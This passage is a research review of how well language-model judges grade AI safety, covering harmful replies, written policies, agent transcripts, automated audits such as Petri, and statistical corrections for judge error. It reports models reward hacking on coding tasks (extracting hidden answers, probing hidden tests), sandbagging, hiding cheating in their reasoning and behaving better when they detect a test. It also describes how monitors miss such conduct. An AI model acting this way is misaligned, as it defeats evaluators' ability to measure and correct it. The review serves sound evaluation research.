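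GPT-4o mini also did well in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), matching human labels on 93% of 200 replies, so newer judge models can't be the whole explanation. Sampling probably matters more, because none of these studies limited its check to replies that another judge had already flagged. Their samples should therefore include many clear refusals and clear cases of compliance.

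In some of these studies, the people and the judge also worked from the same definition of harm, which removes the kind of dispute that split the judges on financial advice. Small points in a definition can matter, such as how to grade incoherent replies. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between people and a majority vote of three open-weight judges. Those judges were told to count incoherent replies as safe, whereas the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no level for them.

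A judge can agree well with human labels overall and still err mostly in one direction. Of GPT-4o mini's 14 disagreements with the human labels, 13 were harmful replies that it called safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found only false alarms among StrongREJECT's errors, because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. To find out which way a judge errs, people have to label some replies that it flagged and some that it didn't.

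Agreement is weaker when recognising harm takes professional knowledge. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two experts on replies from an artificial mental-health counsellor. The judge and the experts agreed on 78% to 87% of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge found more than 91% of the replies that the experts considered harmful, but these figures imply that it also flagged at least half of the replies they considered harmless. Such a judge could select replies for an expert to read, but on its own it would label many harmless replies as harmful.

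### Grading against a written policy

A company can settle many disputes about the standard by putting its own safety policy in the judge's prompt as the rubric. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared this with giving the judge examples, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they labelled themselves. With these posts, as with a model's replies, the judge has to apply a policy to a text, sometimes with images.

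With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 on randomly chosen posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Detailed rules and exceptions were the most useful part of the policy. Across the judges, they roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25% over short definitions of each label. Only 2.7% of the random posts were unsafe, so the share of unsafe posts each judge found is based on about 25 posts.

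Typical examples of each label worked about as well for Gemini 3.5 (F1 0.59), but labelling the posts cost 2.7 times as much. Retrieving the violations most similar to each post did much worse, because the judges then flagged too many posts, especially as rude. This was probably because the safe examples came from a separate collection and the program didn't choose them for similarity. A harmless post therefore appeared beside similar violations and dissimilar safe posts. The labels on the violations also came from Bluesky's system, and when people reviewed a sample of posts it had labelled, they considered 16% safe.

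Fine-tuning a judge for one policy seems to make it harder to steer with another. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts. That rose to 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. The general model Meta built it from reached 0.44 with the same policy.

A detailed policy still leaves room for interpretation. When two judges with the full policy disagreed about a post, two of the researchers each chose the better decision, and they agreed only weakly (kappa = 0.27).

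Long policies are also hard to apply exactly. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, gave judges 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three versions of a policy, and had them list every rule that the chatbot had broken. The simplest version has about 16 independent rules. The next adds exceptions and conditions, for about 29 in all, and the hardest rewrites the policy in invented terms. These are GPT-5.5's results:

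| Policy | Rules | Exact list right | Estimated mistakes per conversation | Estimated share of rules wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 0.6 | 4% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 1.0 | 4% |
| In invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 2.5 | 7% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the published overlap between GPT-5.5's lists and the correct ones, and they assume that it missed rules about as often as it wrongly added them. By this estimate, the fall from 54% to 35% is due more to the larger number of rules than to a higher error rate per rule. A team that only needs to know whether a reply broke any rule may get much better results than the exact-match figures. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels, which came from votes among language models. Human experts agreed with just over 90% of the labels they checked.

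Checking one rule at a time helped a smaller judge much more than it helped GPT-5.5. The average share of exactly right lists rose from 13.6% to 32.3% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open-weight model built to apply user-written policies, and from 34.9% to 37.1% for GPT-5.5. Smaller models also gained most from item-by-item grading in RAND's tests on biology answers. But Zhang and colleagues also arranged the relevant parts of the policy for the judge in the one-rule test, so splitting the task may not account for the whole gain.

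A judge may also refuse to grade harmful material. GPT-5.5 declined 7.9% of these cases and Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1%. Zhang and colleagues left the declined cases out of the scores. If judges refuse most often when the content is most harmful, leaving those cases out makes the model being tested look safer. A program that records an unreadable verdict as "safe" has the same effect. Refused cases therefore need a separate count, and a person or another judge has to grade them.

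## How well can judges grade deception, cheating and unsafe actions?

Many AI systems are now agents, which are language models that use tools, for example to run code, send email or edit files. To grade an agent's conduct, a judge reads a transcript of its messages, its actions and their results, often with its written reasoning.

Unsafe actions are harder to grade than a single reply, partly because the harm may come from a sequence of steps. Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a folder at step 4 and makes the folder public at step 30. Either step could be harmless alone, so a judge that checks one action at a time would miss the leak.

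Deception is also hard to grade because it depends on the agent's intent. Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests pass when some fail. It may have misread the results or hidden the failures. The transcript shows whether the agent ran the tests and what they returned, but only its written reasoning might show its intent. People who label transcripts have no better evidence of intent, so the label "deceptive" is their interpretation.

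### How AgentAuditor retrieves past verdicts

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, adapted retrieved examples to this kind of grading. Their frozen judge sees three similar past cases, each with a reasoned verdict. The system has three stages:

1. The judge model reads every record of an agent's conduct and describes the scenario (such as online shopping), the risk (such as biased content) and the agent's behaviour (such as misusing a tool). An embedding model turns the record and each description into a vector.
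2. A program joins the four vectors for each record and groups similar records into clusters, about a tenth as many as there are records. It picks the record nearest the centre of each cluster. The judge model receives the human label for that record, safe or unsafe, and writes reasoning that leads to it.
3. For a new record, the program finds the eight stored cases with the most similar text. It ranks these again by their descriptions and puts the best three in the prompt, with their reasoning.

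The second ranking uses a weighted sum of cosine similarities:

score = *w*ₛ cos(scenarios) + *w*ᵣ cos(risks) + *w*_b cos(behaviours).

Suppose an agent has to free disk space and deletes a folder of invoices without checking what is in it. In one stored case, an agent safely deleted temporary files, and the similarities for scenario, risk and behaviour are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. In another, an agent cancelled a customer's flight without asking, and the similarities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. With equal weights of one third, the first case scores 0.5 and the second 0.7. The flight case ranks higher because it involves the same kind of mistake, although the subject is different. This only partly fixes the problem of searches that match only the topic, because the program can only reorder the eight cases that the text search has already found.

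People supply just one label for each stored case. The judge model writes the reasons itself, already knowing the answer.

### What the judge gained

Luo and colleagues also built ASSEBench, a test set of 2,293 records of agents' conduct. Of these, 817 concern security, meaning whether the agent resisted a deliberate attack from outside, and 1,476 concern safety, meaning harm that comes from the agent's own flaws. Human experts labelled each record safe or unsafe and marked the borderline ones. The table gives the accuracy of four judges with a plain prompt and with AgentAuditor, on both parts of ASSEBench and on an older test set called R-Judge. ShieldAgent is a small model fine-tuned for this task.

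| Judge | R-Judge | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81.2% → 96.1% | 72.3% → 93.2% | 67.8% → 90.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.0% → 94.3% | 77.2% → 92.3% | 81.5% → 87.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% → 94.0% | 68.7% → 89.6% | 77.0% → 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 75.4% | 49.7% → 81.0% | 54.2% → 76.4% |
| ShieldAgent, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 84.0% | 85.1% |

These large gains took the three bigger judges past the fine-tuned model. Part of the gain comes from learning how strictly each test set was labelled. Luo and colleagues relabelled the borderline safety records twice, once strictly and once leniently, while the plain judges used the same prompt for both. Plain Gemini was right on 68.0% of records by the strict labels and 82.6% by the lenient ones. With AgentAuditor, it was right on 91.3% and 91.4%, because the retrieved cases were labelled by the same standard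 as the test records. A rubric that stated each standard might have produced some of this gain without examples.

With AgentAuditor, Gemini matched the final labels about as often as a single human annotator did: 96.1% against an average of 95.7% on R-Judge, 99.4% against 99.3% on AgentHarm, and 93.2% against 94.3% on the security records. Luo and colleagues call this human-level performance, which is fair for these records. They left the stored cases out of the scoring, but those cases came from the same test set as the records being graded. The program also chose which cases to store after processing all the records, though not their labels. This setup suits a team with a fixed set of transcripts, which can label a tenth of them and have the judge grade the rest. The results are weaker evidence of how well the judge would grade future agents.

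### Similar cases and written reasons

Luo and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version with Gemini on R-Judge. The last column is an estimate calculated from the published accuracy, F1 and share of unsafe records found.

| Version of the judge | Accuracy | Unsafe records found | Safe records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 81.2% | 82.6% | 20% |
| Judge reasons first, no examples | 77.8% | 89.6% | 35% |
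| All stored cases, with reasons | 72.0% | 84.9% | 42% |
| Three random cases, with reasons | 82.8% | 92.7% | 28% |
| Three similar cases, without reasons | 83.3% | 81.2% | 14% |
| Three similar cases with reasons, chosen by text alone | 94.1% | 92.9% | 5% |
| Full system | 96.1% | 96.3% | 4% |

Similar cases beat random ones by 13 points, a much bigger advantage than in most of the earlier comparisons of retrieved and random examples. Copying labels can't be the main cause, because adding three similar cases without reasons improved on the plain prompt by only 2 points. The larger gain required both similar cases and an explanation of why each was safe or unsafe. Describing the scenario, risk and behaviour added only the last 2 points.

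Reasoning without examples made this judge worse. It found more of the unsafe records but also flagged many more safe ones, which Luo and colleagues attribute to overanalysing unlikely risks. Good examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the judge which risks to ignore.

When Luo and colleagues left out the clustering step, accuracy fell to 73.6%, well below the plain prompt. This is hard to explain, because the judge still received the three most similar cases. The system may therefore be sensitive to which cases people label. Luo and colleagues also found that wrong labels among the stored cases reduce the system's benefit.

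### Cheating on coding tasks

Agents that write code sometimes cheat, for example by finding the expected answers and copying them into a program. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

Judges do well when the evidence is all in one place. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a judge labelled an agent's actions by type, mostly one at a time. Its average kappa with three human annotators was 0.93 over 15,610 labels. The study wasn't about cheating, but it suggests that reading the individual steps of a coding log isn't the main obstacle to grading it.

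Judges are less reliable when they have to put many steps together. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three annotators on 200 coding-agent runs. The judges agreed strongly with the annotators about which files an agent had read, whether it had left its environment intact and whether it had used up resources. They agreed less about whether it had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action in a long log and working out the combined result.

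Judges don't face this difficulty on short, self-contained problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested judges on agents that solved programming-contest problems. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution as cheating and, as far as the researchers know, missed no real cheating. But the researchers expect larger code bases to be much harder to judge, and cite earlier work in which judges did substantially worse on real software projects, from SWE-bench, than on contest problems.

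Many judges in the same study missed cheating on one contest problem that had an incorrect test case. The researchers call this a debatable edge case that their prompt didn't cover. People can disagree about whether it is cheating to write special code to pass a test whose expected answer is wrong, so the rubric has to include a rule for it.

The judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026) also disagreed when standards were unclear. The benchmark plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and checks whether agents take them. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs (kappa 0.87), but kappa fell to 0.52 on tasks where the data contained no real signal to learn, because the two judges had different thresholds for what counted as noise.

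Agreement with people was lower, with each judge matching the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases. The two judges gave the same verdict in 23 of these cases, and 18 of those verdicts matched the human label, so five of each judge's six errors were shared. The researchers describe this as a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

Agreement with people was better in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), where Gemini 2.5 Pro and human experts judged whether agents had behaved safely in situations that gave them an incentive to game their rewards. Gemini and the experts disagreed on at most two of 40 cases per agent. In a separate test of how agents create and reuse tools, kappa was 0.72 for one agent and 0.82 for another, with only 25 cases each.

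### METR's labelled transcripts

The largest of these test sets, MALT, comes from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates the abilities and behaviour of AI models. MALT holds 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People confirmed 103 cases in which a model cheated without being told to. In one case, a model had to speed up a script that trained a second model. The script still had to do the training, but the first model submitted a link to the untrained model instead.

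METR tested how well judges recognise reward hacking and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. For reward hacking, the best judges with ordinary prompts had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. The best score for sandbagging was 0.91. When the cutoff was set to flag 5% of honest runs, the best judges caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones.

That is good enough to select transcripts for a person to read, but too error-prone for automatic verdicts when cheating is rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 involve cheating, such a judge would flag eight or nine of them along with about 50 honest runs.

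These scores may also overstate how well the judges detect cheating. METR found the cheating by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using some automated classification. It then reviewed the results by hand. Cheating that left none of these traces would be missing from the test. METR presumed that another 8,229 runs were honest without reviewing them, and estimates that 6% of these are mislabelled. That is about 490 runs, more than twice the number of unprompted examples of bad behaviour in the whole collection. Because of these likely errors, METR left the unreviewed runs out of its tests of judges.

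### One model with three scores

How capable a model appears can depend on how its cheating is graded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

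| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The same runs can produce such different results because the success rate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the cheating runs are left out. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so tasks of this length would be beyond the horizon, well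 within it or exactly at it, respectively.

The differences in the table come from METR's choice of rule, but detection errors have a similar effect. If a judge misses a cheating run, the run counts as a success under all three rules, which raises the lower estimates. A false accusation turns an honest success into a failure under METR's usual rule. Even perfect detection wouldn't show whether a model that cheated on a task could have solved it honestly. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

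METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models.

### Flattery and dependence in conversation

Harmful conduct in conversation can be subtle too. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as human, become attached to them or keep talking longer than they need to. Its nine testable requirements include not inventing personal experiences and not flattering the user. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether a reply breaks a given requirement.

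In a first check, six people labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each reply. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), about as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%, kappa 0.76).

A second check, with 20 new replies for each requirement, was less favourable. The judge's kappa with people was 0.65, compared with 0.73 between people. The table gives the agreement with people for some of the requirements and for all nine together:

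| Fault in the reply | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 95.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| Expressing emotions | 85.0% | 92.5% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Going along with doubtful claims | 80.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Flattery | 90.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% | 57.5% |
| All nine requirements | 86.7% | 82.2% | 79.4% | 71.7% |

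An invented childhood or hobby is easy to spot in the text, but recognizing flattery requires judging whether the praise exceeds what the user's message deserves. All three judges were much worse than people at recognizing flattery. Each row has only 20 replies, so a figure of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, but the gap for flattery is large enough to take seriously.

Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 or Gemini as the judge hardly changed the ranking of the 26 chatbots in the study (rank correlations were at least 0.96), although GPT-5.4 agreed with people much less often. A judge may therefore be good enough to show which of two chatbots flatters more, but not to measure how often either does.

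Longer conversations give a judge more chances to make mistakes. Huang and colleagues also tested conversations of two to five turns, counting a conversation as a violation if any reply was bad. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies and its errors are independent, it will flag 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) of conversations with five acceptable replies. The second human check used only replies to opening messages, so its agreement figures may not apply to whole conversations.

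### When people disagree more than judges do

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) grades whether a chatbot supports the user's ability to make their own choices, which is even more open to dispute. For each of six behaviours, such as encouraging learning or leaving important decisions to the user, the judge starts at 10 points and subtracts points for faults on a list. For example, if a student asks for guidance but not the answer, the judge deducts 7 points for giving a complete solution and 4 for failing to ask guiding questions. A reply with both faults scores 0, since scores can't be negative.

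In a study by Sturgeon and colleagues, four judges agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.80 for each reported pair. Agreement varied by behaviour. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, alpha was 0.93 for leaving decisions to the user but 0.63 for encouraging learning.

They also paid 468 people to grade 900 of the replies, about five per reply. Alpha was 0.58 between o3 and the average human score, and averaged 0.32 between one person and the average of the others. This supports using o3 in place of a single paid annotator, but that is a low standard when people agree so little.

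We can roughly estimate how well a perfect judge could have done. If alpha behaved like a correlation, an alpha of 0.32 between one person and the average of about four others would imply a correlation of about 0.2 between any two people. A judge that exactly captured the view these people share would then have a correlation of only about 0.75 with the average of five of them, so o3's 0.58 leaves room for improvement but isn't as poor as it looks.

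Sturgeon and colleagues read some of the cases where the judge and the paid annotators disagreed, and they tended to side with the judge. The annotators may have spent too little time or known too little about the subject. But the researchers wrote the rubric themselves, so independent experts, such as teachers for the questions about learning, would be a better check.

### Judges in automated audits

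Developers also use judges to search for bad behaviour that nobody has defined precisely in advance. In Anthropic's open-source auditing tool *Petri* (2025), a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model acts it out with the model being tested, playing the user and inventing the results of tool calls. A judge then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions by default, including deception of the user, self-preservation and a general category for misaligned behaviour.

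Transcripts often contain tens of thousands of tokens, so the judge first quotes the important passages, then uses the quotations to write its summary and justify its scores. Anthropic found that this greatly reduced the number of details the judge made up, but reported no figures for the improvement.

Early judges sometimes scored a transcript as misaligned even when the rubric excluded the behaviour. Adding other scoring dimensions, such as "disappointing behavior", sometimes helped, apparently because the judge could then record a concern without calling it misalignment. The same approach might work for other judges that grade one narrow fault in a long text.

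In the first large test, five models took turns as auditor and judge. Each tested model produced 555 transcripts from 111 situations, and all five judges scored every transcript, giving 2,775 sets of scores per tested model. There was slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

Anthropic warns that the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many of the situations aren't designed to produce the behaviour being scored. It finds comparisons between models more informative. But those comparisons depend on the judge missing about the same share of bad behaviour in each model, and a model that deceives more skilfully would look more honest. Anthropic advises users to calibrate the judge on a small set of transcripts they have reviewed themselves.

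Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has also linked Petri with Bloom, another open-source tool, which assesses specific behaviours in more detail.

A judge can grade a transcript correctly, but the grade can still be misleading if the tested model detected the test and behaved better than usual. Anthropic suspects that this slightly lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests more realistic.

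### When the written reasoning leaves out the motive

Agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge can read it for signs of intent. In METR's tests on MALT, access to this reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking but was essential for detecting sandbagging. METR's explanation is that cheating leaves evidence in the code, while deliberate failure may look the same as an honest mistake.

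Reasoning that doesn't reflect what drove the action therefore reduces the judge's accuracy most in the cases where the judge needs that reasoning. Suppose two agents submit the same wrong formula after the same steps, one because it couldn't find the right formula and the other because it wanted to seem less capable. If both write that the problem was difficult, their transcripts are identical, and no prompt or set of examples can help a judge tell them apart. The innocent explanation might even make the judge more lenient than if it had seen no reasoning.

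MALT doesn't test this situation. To collect examples of sandbagging, METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do badly on purpose. Another model then removed any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning but left statements such as "I want to sabotage this task". The judges did well partly because the reasoning often stated the aim openly.

METR also rewrote the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer or in a mixture of languages, and the judges did about as well as before. But in the example METR gives, the rewrite still describes the same thoughts in broken sentences. The test shows that judges can follow reasoning that is hard to read, but not that they can grade reasoning that conceals the motive.

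Models differ greatly in how often they conceal cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used a judge to label whether the agent's reasoning in confirmed cases of reward hacking acknowledged or concealed the cheating. In one setting, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B acknowledged it in 70% of cases, Llama 3.1 8B in 0.4% and Gemma 3 12B in none. A judge that relied on these acknowledgements would catch most of Qwen's cheating but almost none of the other two models'.

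Judges and people also differ over what counts as deceptive reasoning. In the same study, GPT-5.5 called the reasoning deceptive in 35.4% of 491 cases, while a human annotator did so in 24.0% of a random sample of 150. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5.5 and the annotator agreed on 87.3% of the sample (kappa 0.70). The study used Claude Opus 4.8 as its main judge because it agreed best with the annotator. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how much two people would have disagreed.

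Training could make written reasoning less informative, because a model penalised for mentioning cheating in its reasoning may learn to omit the mention and keep cheating. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. It also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that more serious problems would have been noticed too. If later models behaved badly much less often, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to evade detection.

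When a transcript doesn't show the agent's motive, evidence from outside it can sometimes help. In one MALT run, the agent gave up after using about half of its token allowance, although other models and people had completed the same task. This comparison doesn't prove that the agent failed on purpose, and METR notes that such behaviour can have innocent causes. But it gives a person a reason to investigate, even if the agent's reasoning mentions only how hard the task was.

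## How can failure rates be estimated from a judge that makes mistakes?

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 transcripts of an agent's work, and 20 of them are bad. Its sensitivity, the share of bad transcripts it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of acceptable transcripts it leaves unflagged, is 0.95. The judge flags 16 of the 20 bad transcripts and 49 of the 980 acceptable ones. It therefore flags 6.5% of all the transcripts, more than three times the true failure rate of 2%.

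Missed cases lower the flagged rate and false alarms raise it. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms outnumber missed cases because far more transcripts are acceptable than bad. This judge would still flag 5% of transcripts if none were bad. The two errors cancel out only when 20% of transcripts are bad, and above that the flagged rate is below the true rate. The flagged rate also understates progress. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate falls only from 6.5% to about 5.8%.

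### Working back to the true rate

If θ is the true rate, the judge should flag

flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for θ gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. In the example, it gives an estimated failure rate of (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags bad and acceptable transcripts at the same rate.

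The correction is exact only if the two error rates are. Here is what it returns if the team has the specificity slightly wrong:

| Specificity used in the formula | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (true value) | 2.0% |
| 0.94 | 0.7% |
| 0.93 | −0.7% |

If a team estimates specificity from 200 acceptable transcripts, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Dividing by 0.75 gives a standard error of about 2 points for the corrected failure rate, which is as large as the rate itself.

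*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The judge correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the estimated false alarm rate was 3.2%, and the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged a smaller share of pairs as similar. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false alarm rate of about 1% to 9%. If the judge flagged 5% of pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

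The study dealt with this by bootstrapping. It redrew the sample of papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper are related. A team with several transcripts per task should redraw whole tasks for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

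[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J².

Here *p* is the fraction of the *n* judged transcripts that were flagged, *q*₀ is the specificity, *q*₁ is the sensitivity, and people have graded *m*₀ acceptable and *m*₁ bad transcripts. When θ is small, the factor θ² makes the last term close to zero, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. The paper's rule for dividing the human labels is *m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1)√((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)), which in the example gives about seven acceptable transcripts for every bad one.

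In one example, where the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, about 200 labels are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. But the judge flags 30% of responses, which equals its false alarm rate, so the corrected failure rate is zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. If the judge flagged 50% of responses, the same formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels.

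### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's average error without estimating sensitivity or specificity. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically. People grade a random sample of the judged outputs, and the estimate is

average judge grade on all outputs − average of (judge grade − human grade) on the sample.

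Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of 10,000 transcripts, and people grade 200 of them. In this sample, the judge flags 14 (7%) and people find 5 bad (2.5%), so the judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high. The estimated failure rate is 6.5% − 4.5% = 2.0%. The same formula works for scores from 1 to 10.

A tuned version, PPI++, controls how much weight the judge gets:

human average on the sample + λ × (judge average on all outputs − judge average on the sample).

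Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the judge in the example, the best value is about 0.24, which gives an estimate of 2.5% + 0.24 × (6.5% − 7%), or 2.4%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table shows the standard errors, in percentage points, that its formulas give for the same judge with 500 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge grades.

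| Method | True rate 2% | True rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.63 | 2.19 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 1.81 |
| Prediction-powered | 1.01 | 1.47 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 0.57 | 1.40 |

Compared with using human labels alone, adding the judge makes every estimate of the common behaviour's rate more precise, and tuning reduces the number of labels needed for the same precision by 59%. For the rare behaviour, both untuned corrections are less precise than human labels alone, and tuning saves only 18% of the labels. The judge's false alarms for this behaviour outnumber the bad transcripts by more than two to one, so its flags contain little information about the true rate.

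Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, their condition implies that the correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. They also tested seven judges on public votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

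Chen and colleagues ran their own test on Arena votes from three comparisons, using about 10% of the votes in each as human labels. In some cases, intervals from raw judge grades never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the tuned method. Chen and colleagues didn't test human labels alone, but a standard interval from the same 41 to 49 votes would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. With judges this weak, the tuned method's advantage over Rogan–Gladen seems to come mainly from giving the judge little weight.

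### Which transcripts should people grade?

If people grade *n* random transcripts and find nothing bad, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 clean transcripts. To estimate a rate with a standard error of a quarter of its size, people need to grade enough transcripts to find about 16 bad ones. This takes 784 transcripts if the rate is 2%, and about 16,000 if it is 0.1%.

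The judge can reduce this number by helping to choose what people read. Suppose it has graded 10,000 transcripts, and people grade random samples of the flagged and unflagged ones separately:

| Group | Transcripts | Actually bad | Graded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 160 (24.6%) | 100 |
| Unflagged | 9,350 | 40 (0.4%) | 217 |

The estimate is 0.065 × (share bad among the flagged) + 0.935 × (share bad among the unflagged). In theory, these 317 labels give the same standard error as 784 random ones, 0.5 percentage points. But there is a 39% chance that the unflagged sample contains no bad transcripts, and the estimate then leaves out the judge's misses. A team should therefore grade more unflagged transcripts than the calculated number and report the upper limit for misses.

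These samples also can't be pooled without weighting to measure the judge's error rates. People would find about 25 bad transcripts among the flagged ones they graded and one among the unflagged, which would suggest a sensitivity of 96%. The true sensitivity is 80%. Each graded flagged transcript represents only 6.5 transcripts, while each graded unflagged one represents 43, so the counts have to be weighted by those numbers.

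If the judge gives scores or probabilities, a program can divide the transcripts into finer groups. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group outputs by the judge's confidence and estimate a failure rate for each group. Their method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the grades, but it only considers error rates within a range supported by the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces random error. The method reduced mean squared error by at most about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the gains came mostly when labels were scarce.

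Importance sampling gives each output its own chance of selection, higher where a failure seems likely, and weights each selected result by one divided by that chance. The estimate can be badly wrong when the judge is confidently mistaken. For example, a missed failure with a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 failures if it is selected, which adds 10 percentage points to the estimated rate for 10,000 transcripts. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) combines importance sampling with stratification, dividing the outputs into groups first to limit the errors caused by unreliable scores.

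For extremely rare failures, even this may not find enough cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) studies failure rates down to a few in 100,000. At 5 in 100,000, a random sample of 1,024 outputs has only a 5% chance of containing a failure. ALE amplifies failures and uses importance sampling to estimate the original rate. Its estimates tracked direct counts well on simpler tasks. On more realistic programming tasks, where failures could take several forms, some estimates were far too low because the amplified samples missed certain forms. Others were far too high because one rare failure had a huge weight.

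### When the labels come from other data

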